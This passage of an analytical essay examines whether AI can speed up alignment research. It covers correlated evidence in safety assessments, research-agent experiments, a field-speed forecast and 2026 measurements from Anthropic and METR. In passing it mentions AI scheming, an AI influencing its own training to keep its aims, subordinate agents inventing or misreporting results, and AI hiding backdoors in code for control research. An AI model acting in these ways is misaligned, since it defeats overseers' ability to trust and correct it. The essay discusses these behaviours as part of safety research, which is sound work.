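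The paper describes a hypothetical case in which ten studies each find evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. It gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented. Suppose a study gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. Each positive result then doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the results were independent, ten of them would turn even odds into odds of 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1 per cent chance that the model is unsafe.

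Now suppose all ten studies depend on an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, a study gives a positive result with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. The chance of ten positive results is then:

- safe model: 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107
- unsafe model: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0108

The chance that the model is unsafe is 0.0108 / (0.107 + 0.0108), or about 9 per cent. This is ninety times what somebody would calculate by treating the studies as independent, although every study is correct about its own results. More studies hardly help:

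| Positive studies | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | almost zero | 9% |

If the model is unsafe and the assumption is false, studies produce positive results just as often as they would for a safe model. That combination starts out a tenth as likely as a safe model, so the probability that the model is unsafe can't fall below one in eleven, however many studies there are.

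Researchers who know about the shared assumption can reduce the risk it creates. If five studies rely on it and the other five rely on an unrelated assumption that also has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the risk falls to 1.6 per cent. The researchers could also test the shared assumption. If they reduced the chance that it is false from 10 to 5 per cent, the risk would fall from 9 to about 5 per cent.

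Some links between studies are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others may stay hidden. Studies can also be unrelated in pairs but connected as a group. For example, knowing the result of one fair coin flip doesn't help predict a second flip or whether the two match, but any two of these facts determine the third. Links can also change over time, for example if an AI learned to influence its own training to keep its aims. Every study that had assumed this was impossible would then fail together. Engineers who write safety arguments for other kinds of systems have methods for mapping such dependencies, but they can only map the ones they have thought of.

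Readers of a summary of the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recognised the problem from finance. One described how analysts before 2008 priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Each calculation was sensible on its own, but together they were disastrously wrong once prices fell. The reader doubted that better ways of adding up the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question how they had framed the problem.

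Another reader thought people would be less gullible than the paper implies. They would know that AI-written research contains faults, even if they couldn't say where, and would give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade people only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, AI's mistakes mostly waste effort, which in the simple model means a smaller k.

Careful people would probably do this, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose a cautious reader lets each positive study multiply the odds by 1.25 instead of 2. After ten studies the reader puts the risk at just under 10 per cent, which happens to be about right. After a hundred, the same rule gives a risk of less than one in a billion, while the true figure is still 9 per cent. The reader would have to limit how much all the studies together could count for, and setting that limit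 correctly would require some idea of what the studies have in common.

### Whether experts caught the mistakes

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, gives some evidence about fuzzy research. AI agents attempted the questions studied in two unpublished papers, and the people who had written those papers rejected both attempts. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model is handling data unlike its training data. On a scale of one to six, the reviewers gave the agents' papers a two and a one.

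The reviewers easily found the mistakes. In the second case, the agent tried several signals, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An agent would make the same mistake in a safety assessment if it ran a few tests for scheming, found nothing, and concluded that the model wasn't scheming. But Nguyen had already worked on the question for months, while people assessing a new kind of AI will have no finished answer to compare with the agent's.

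The agents also had AI reviewers, including copies of the same model that saw only the finished paper. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found, and over dozens of rounds the copies never recommended acceptance. This is encouraging for using AI to check AI, but the reviews listed the fatal faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. None of the drafts was good, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

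Kirgis and colleagues suggest that training research agents with a reliable AI reviewer could bring quick progress. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, this training would also concentrate the agents' remaining mistakes among those the reviewer misses.

Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would manipulate or cherry-pick their results, but the agents were more honest than that. They began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The experiment supports the view that AI is much better at crisp tasks than fuzzy ones, but it doesn't directly support the claim that people will overlook AI's mistakes, because it could only record mistakes that somebody had found.

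### Leike's case for optimism

In January 2026, a few months before the institute's paper, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. Anthropic's main evidence comes from automated audits of the kind Chen and colleagues later used. Over six months of 2025, each new Claude model he mentions did better than the last. Simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one family of dangerous behaviour, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment.

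Leike accepts that aligning a superintelligence is unsolved and may be extremely difficult, but he still holds his 2022 view that people can leave the problem to an AI that does alignment research. He thinks they will be able to follow the AI's work because alignment research is their own field.

He also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. He doesn't think this will necessarily block automated alignment research, because much of the field now has scores to aim at and decisions that need taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time. He suggests that if agents have poor taste, people could let them try many things, keep the interesting findings, and have agents replicate those many times.

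The time researchers spend on decisions of taste is a poor measure of how much taste matters, because a decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether the next six months of work are useful. Replication helps correct for bad luck and faulty code, but as the table shows, it doesn't correct a shared assumption, because each replication adds another study of the same kind.

Pfau replied to Leike that every part of research involves fuzzy judgement, so people can't isolate it and check it. Even an agent that only writes code must decide what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. Leike answered that most of these decisions don't matter much. He expects that for some time people will still evaluate the important results, and that when they see agents making the same error they can change the instructions. Pfau then added that experienced scientists develop a sense of what is worth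 pursuing that they find hard to explain, and that an AI doing many papers' worth of work in a week may develop such a sense much faster. People would then have to follow it without understanding it or give up much of the speed.

Leike's answer holds as long as people understand the research about as well as the agents do. It applies better to the first automated researchers than to their successors, and he says that scaling far beyond human ability is a problem for the automated researcher to solve. That leaves Bowkis and colleagues' main worry, the later links in the chain, mostly unanswered. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more cautiously optimistic, arguing that models are becoming better aligned, but too slowly to match the higher stakes that come with their abilities.

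### Two possible remedies

Developers can't simply train an AI on human verdicts about hard fuzzy tasks, because those verdicts are unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this problem.

One approach is generalisation, which means training an AI on a related task that people can judge and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, to get an AI to design tests that reveal whether a model is honest, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The AI might learn a great deal about what makes models lie, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it will learn to predict flawed tests. Because people can't judge the original task, developers also can't check whether the skill has carried over. They would need a theory that predicts how training generalises, or a better way to judge the task.

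Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI's skill at writing doesn't show that skill at fuzzy tasks comes automatically, because people can judge writing reliably and so can train AI on it directly.

Scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise work they couldn't evaluate alone, might be the better way to judge the task. Most of these methods divide a hard question into easier ones. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, a human judge may only have to settle the one step the AIs disagree on. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. The methods help if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, and nobody yet knows whether that is true for alignment research.

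Combining the answers is also difficult. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the same doubt may affect several of them. Someone who combines them without knowing about the shared doubt will repeat the mistake in the ten-paper example. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method handles this problem satisfactorily.

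Researchers are working on both problems. Leike (2026) explained that Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its first automated researchers because most alignment research isn't crisp. Pfau, who now works on scalable oversight at the organisation Resolution, reports that a debate-like method beat simple voting by about 20 percentage points. Most of the gain came from averaging over several criticisms and rebuttals, and searching for the strongest criticism added little in most settings. Averaging removes errors that differ from one sample to the next, so this result is little evidence about errors that all the samples share.

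Part of the problem may also be easier than the paper suggests. In a comment on the summary, an engineer who tests machines such as robots said his field has ways to measure whether tests cover the situations that matter, and to find situations that nobody had listed. He agreed that these methods don't help with combining correlated evidence, or with a system that behaves differently when somebody is measuring it.

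Another commenter thought the paper had missed the larger hope that AI will build a theory of alignment from the ground up, compressing centuries of human work into years. A sound theory would make the assessment easier, because people could rely on a few strong results instead of hundreds of weak ones. But the assessment would then depend on the theory's definitions, which people are bad at judging. The institute's argument therefore applies to agent foundations at least as much as to experiments.

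Some of these disagreements could be tested by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a task that experts can judge, and measuring how much an oversight method helps them. They also suggest a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team, with AI's help, tries to find them. The contest would give a first estimate of how many errors go unnoticed, though only for the kinds the first team thought to hide.

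## A forecast of which research speeds up first

Even if AI can do useful alignment research and people can tell when that research is right, the gains cancel out if capabilities research speeds up equally. The chance of finishing in time therefore depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more, and how soon. In early 2026, a forecaster on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, predicted the order in which fields of AI research would become ten times as fast as they were then, without trying to predict dates.

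The forecaster described two futures to show why the order matters. In the first, capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research needs new ideas and speeds up only in 2032. By the time alignment researchers got much help, capabilities researchers would have done work that would have taken 20 years at the old pace. In the second, AI helps solve key alignment problems in 2030, while capabilities research has to wait for more chips and speeds up in 2032.

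### Ten fields and seven factors

The forecaster scored five safety fields and five capabilities fields from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors. A higher score means the field should be easier for AI to speed up. The forecaster then averaged each field's scores, weighting the factors by importance. The table shows the calculation for the lowest-scoring field, alignment theory, and the highest, agent scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

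| Factor | Weight | Alignment theory: score | Alignment theory: weighted points | Agent scaffolding: score | Agent scaffolding: weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Routine work rather than new ideas | 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 7.50 | 11.25 |
| Plenty of published work to learn from | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 5.88 | 1.18 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 1.38 | 3.45 | 7.50 | 18.75 |
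| Little need for more computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 25.00 | 6.62 | 16.55 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 9.00 | 3.60 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 8.75 | 4.38 |
| Total | 8.6 | | 34.8 | | 63.2 |

Dividing each total by 8.6 gives 4.04 for alignment theory and 7.35 for agent scaffolding. The average is 5.21 for the safety fields and 6.45 for the capabilities fields, so the forecaster expects most capabilities fields to reach a tenfold speed-up first. The scores don't measure how much any field will speed up, or when.

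The scores combine the forecaster's judgement, weighted at 62.5 per cent, with ratings of every field by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster based that judgement on skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on the daily work in each field. The emphasis on feedback comes partly from Carlsmith's distinction between research with and without a score to measure progress.

### Alignment theory's one advantage

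Alignment theory gets 25 of its 34.8 points from a single factor, its small need for computing power. If we leave that factor out and divide by the remaining weights, its score falls to 1.6. The same calculation for the other fields gives:

| Field | Type | Score | Score without the computing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.35 | 7.6 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 | 7.8 |
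| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 | 7.2 |
| Post-training (later training that shapes a model's behaviour) | Capabilities | 6.21 | 7.0 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 | 5.2 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.78 | 4.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 | 4.6 |
| Pre-training (first learning to predict text) | Capabilities | 5.37 | 6.7 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 | 3.9 |
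| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 | 1.6 |

Every capabilities field scores higher than every safety field if the computing factor is left out. Including it puts three safety fields ahead of pre-training, because researchers need a lot of chips to test most pre-training ideas.

The weighted average lets a field make up for one weakness with an unrelated strength, which doesn't suit alignment theory. Needing few chips helps a field use abundant AI labour only if the AI can do the work. Weak factors lower the result more in a weighted geometric mean, the kind of average Chen and colleagues used. By that method alignment theory scores 2.7, pre-training 4.6, and agent scaffolding 7.3, almost the same as before. So the forecast's score for alignment theory is probably too high, although the field comes last either way.

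If AI learns to do good conceptual work, it won't have to wait for experiments, as Carlsmith noted, so alignment theory might speed up last but then speed up the most. The forecaster acknowledges that the tenfold threshold is arbitrary and that a field's total progress is what matters. A field that goes three times as fast for two years makes six years of progress at today's pace, while a field that stays at today's pace for 22 months and then goes fifty times as fast for two months makes about ten. In the second case, people would have only those two months to decide whether the new theory was right.

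The forecast's safety average also depends on which fields it includes. It has no separate field for one of Cotton-Barratt's three types of alignment work, the engineering that makes a particular system behave better. Anthropic's agents did well at this, but their work would fall under post-training, which the forecast counts as capabilities research. A sixth safety field with clear scores to aim at would have raised the safety average.

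### Objections from readers

One commenter thought that capabilities research would lose its quick feedback as AI improved. Nearly all capabilities researchers are trying to get more ability for less money, so they have to measure ability. This is easy while models fail at tasks that take minutes or hours. Once a model does well at most week-long tasks, developers must test it on longer ones to find out whether a change has improved it, and each test takes a long time. They would have to make such tests much faster or find a quicker substitute.

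The commenter made two exceptions. Researchers who make training cheaper don't need to measure a model's ability, because they can hold it constant. In pre-training, how well a model predicts text is already a good proxy for its ability. Another commenter expected even that proxy to weaken in the early 2030s, when developers start to run out of text.

The first commenter argued that safety research would suffer less because it never had the long test. Developers want to know whether an AI behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it can take over. Nobody can test this directly by giving the AI enough power to take over and seeing what it does, so safety researchers already use shorter tests.

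We can test this objection in the forecaster's own model. If post-training, training data and agent scaffolding, the three fields without an exception, lost so much feedback that they scored no better on it than the average safety field, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to 5.83. That would halve the gap but leave capabilities research ahead. Feedback alone would close the gap only if the capabilities fields scored slightly worse on it, on average, than the safety fields.

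The objection also assumes that short safety tests are informative. If some dangerous behaviour appears only over days of work, as Chen and colleagues think it may, safety researchers would also need long tests, and they would have no substitute for those tests as well understood as text prediction.

The same commenter criticised the scheming factor because there is a good chance that AI systems at about human level won't scheme, and in that case alignment research might keep up with capabilities research. The commenter wanted the forecast to treat the two cases separately instead of averaging them. The forecaster agreed that this would be better, but replied that dropping the factor doesn't change the conclusion. That is correct, since the gap between the averages narrows only from 1.24 to 0.94.

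Someone else suggested that the forecaster consider whether a field benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. A hundred mediocre ideas for pre-training are of little use, but researchers who study AI control can learn from thousands of examples of an AI hiding a back door in software, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs. The forecaster liked this idea and thought it would favour AI control, testing for dangerous capabilities and producing training data. Two of these are safety fields, so it would help safety slightly.

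The forecaster spent about a week on the project and acknowledges its weaknesses. The result depends on very uncertain weights. The model leaves out whether work can be done in parallel, which steps must wait for people, what happens when AI automates only part of a job, and whether researchers move between fields. Better AI might also speed up every field at nearly the same time, which would make the order less important.

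The weights are less of a problem than the caveat suggests. Computing power is the factor that most favours safety, and its weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the two averages equal. Possible errors in the scores are a bigger worry, because the scores aren't based on measurements of real speed-ups.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

By the end of 2026 there was evidence about one half of the forecast, the speed of capabilities research, and much of it came from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. The automated researcher it hopes to build next is meant to advance "deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How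 is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such an intern would be most useful where people can define the task for it, which is harder in alignment theory than in any other field on the list.

Anthropic published a more detailed measure the same month, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates each piece of the company's AI research on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AI plays no part. At the fourth, it does large portions of a task under close direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the top level, it works without human involvement.

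Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it alone. Anthropic compiled these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that there are no standard methods for this and that using AI to rate work done by AI is risky.

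The index measures who does the work, so it is closer to the share *a* in the simple model than to the speed-up. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up must come partly from the much bigger share of work that people and AI do together.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the speed-up. Its staff were at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, where they saw internal data on unreleased models and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno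 a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

The estimate depends on which models METR counts. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. With models from every developer included, the figure is 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

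A larger weakness of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that outsiders can't check its conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check in a reply quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but the secrecy makes the best outside figure only partly independent.

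Even so, METR's twofold estimate is more credible than the impressions of the company's staff. In informal polls, employees with the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic also told investors that each of its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both numbers are far above METR's estimate, probably because people who write code faster still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try.

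These results came sooner than many forecasters expected. The EA Forum forecast cites a survey in which specialists gave a 20 per cent chance that AI research would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the newsletter issue *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The comparison is rough because the survey question differs from METR's measure.

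METR also saw no evidence of serious obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. In the forecast, safety benefits mainly because a shortage of chips holds back capabilities research. If METR is right, the forecaster may have overestimated that effect.

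METR's figure is an estimate of c, the speed-up of capabilities research. It covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may overstate the wider improvement. There is no comparable estimate of k, the speed-up of alignment research. Suppose c is 2 for the last two years' worth of capabilities work, so that the window lasts one year. If a theoretical program goes 1.4 times as fast in that year, the guess for agent foundations, it does 1.4 years of work instead of the 2 it would have done without either speed-up. With the usual 20-year program and eight-year median, its chance of finishing in time falls slightly, from 18 to 17 per cent.

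### Anthropic's warning to investors

In an amended share prospectus that became public on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the warning was based on the company's internal estimates and its expectations of future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It also warned that it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened, because the data it uses to judge the pace arrive late.

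There is some evidence that this has already happened. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company published in August with the private version that METR read. The public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

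A company could reasonably describe 1.97 as less than 2, particularly as Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the public version did not show how close the figure was to 2. McCandlish promised a report, within weeks of METR's, on where Anthropic stands against its policy. It will be another self-assessment, though Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

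### How much AI labour goes to alignment

A company could make up for the slower automation of alignment research by giving it more AI labour. There is very little evidence about how much alignment research gets. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* no systematic reporting by leading AI companies on how much of their research AI does or how much computing power AI uses for experiments.

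In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to company figures reported in Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because, when computing power advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that power as capabilities work.

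Both numbers are self-reported and come from a single week. They cover all safety work, not only alignment. Anthropic points out that they also undercount research that depends mainly on human thought, and alignment theory is the clearest example. But 6 per cent is far below the 20 per cent that OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team, even allowing for the different ways of counting.

The higher share for AI-led research has two possible explanations. Safety work may contain more of the short tasks that agents do well, as the commenter on task length argued. Or most of the computing power for capabilities may go to large training runs that people still direct, leaving safety with a bigger part of the rest. In the second case, safety would have no special advantage. The published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

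Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. If 12 per cent of them worked on safety, that would be 3,600 agents, though nobody has reported how the agents divide their time. Since April, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has cost more each month than its staff, excluding pay in shares (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). The company did not disclose its spending on safety research in its prospectus, and told investors that the returns on that spending are unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

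If Anthropic raised safety's share of AI-led research from 12 to 24 per cent, safety would get twice the computing power and capabilities would lose only about a seventh of theirs. Safety research wouldn't go twice as fast, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns and people must still judge the results. Alignment theory would gain even less, since it isn't held back by a shortage of computing power.

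The forecaster's proposals include a commitment of this kind, and a rule that a company should use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. At five times today's pace, researchers would do five months of alignment work in that month. Most of the other proposals don't need a company's permission. Safety researchers could build tools that automate parts of their own work, turn more safety problems into tasks that can be scored, and publish detailed research plans and failed experiments for AI to learn from. The forecaster warns that some of this would speed up capabilities research too. Detailed plans look most useful for theory, because they supply some of the insight that AI lacks, and a plan for a theory of agency is unlikely to help anyone build a more powerful model.
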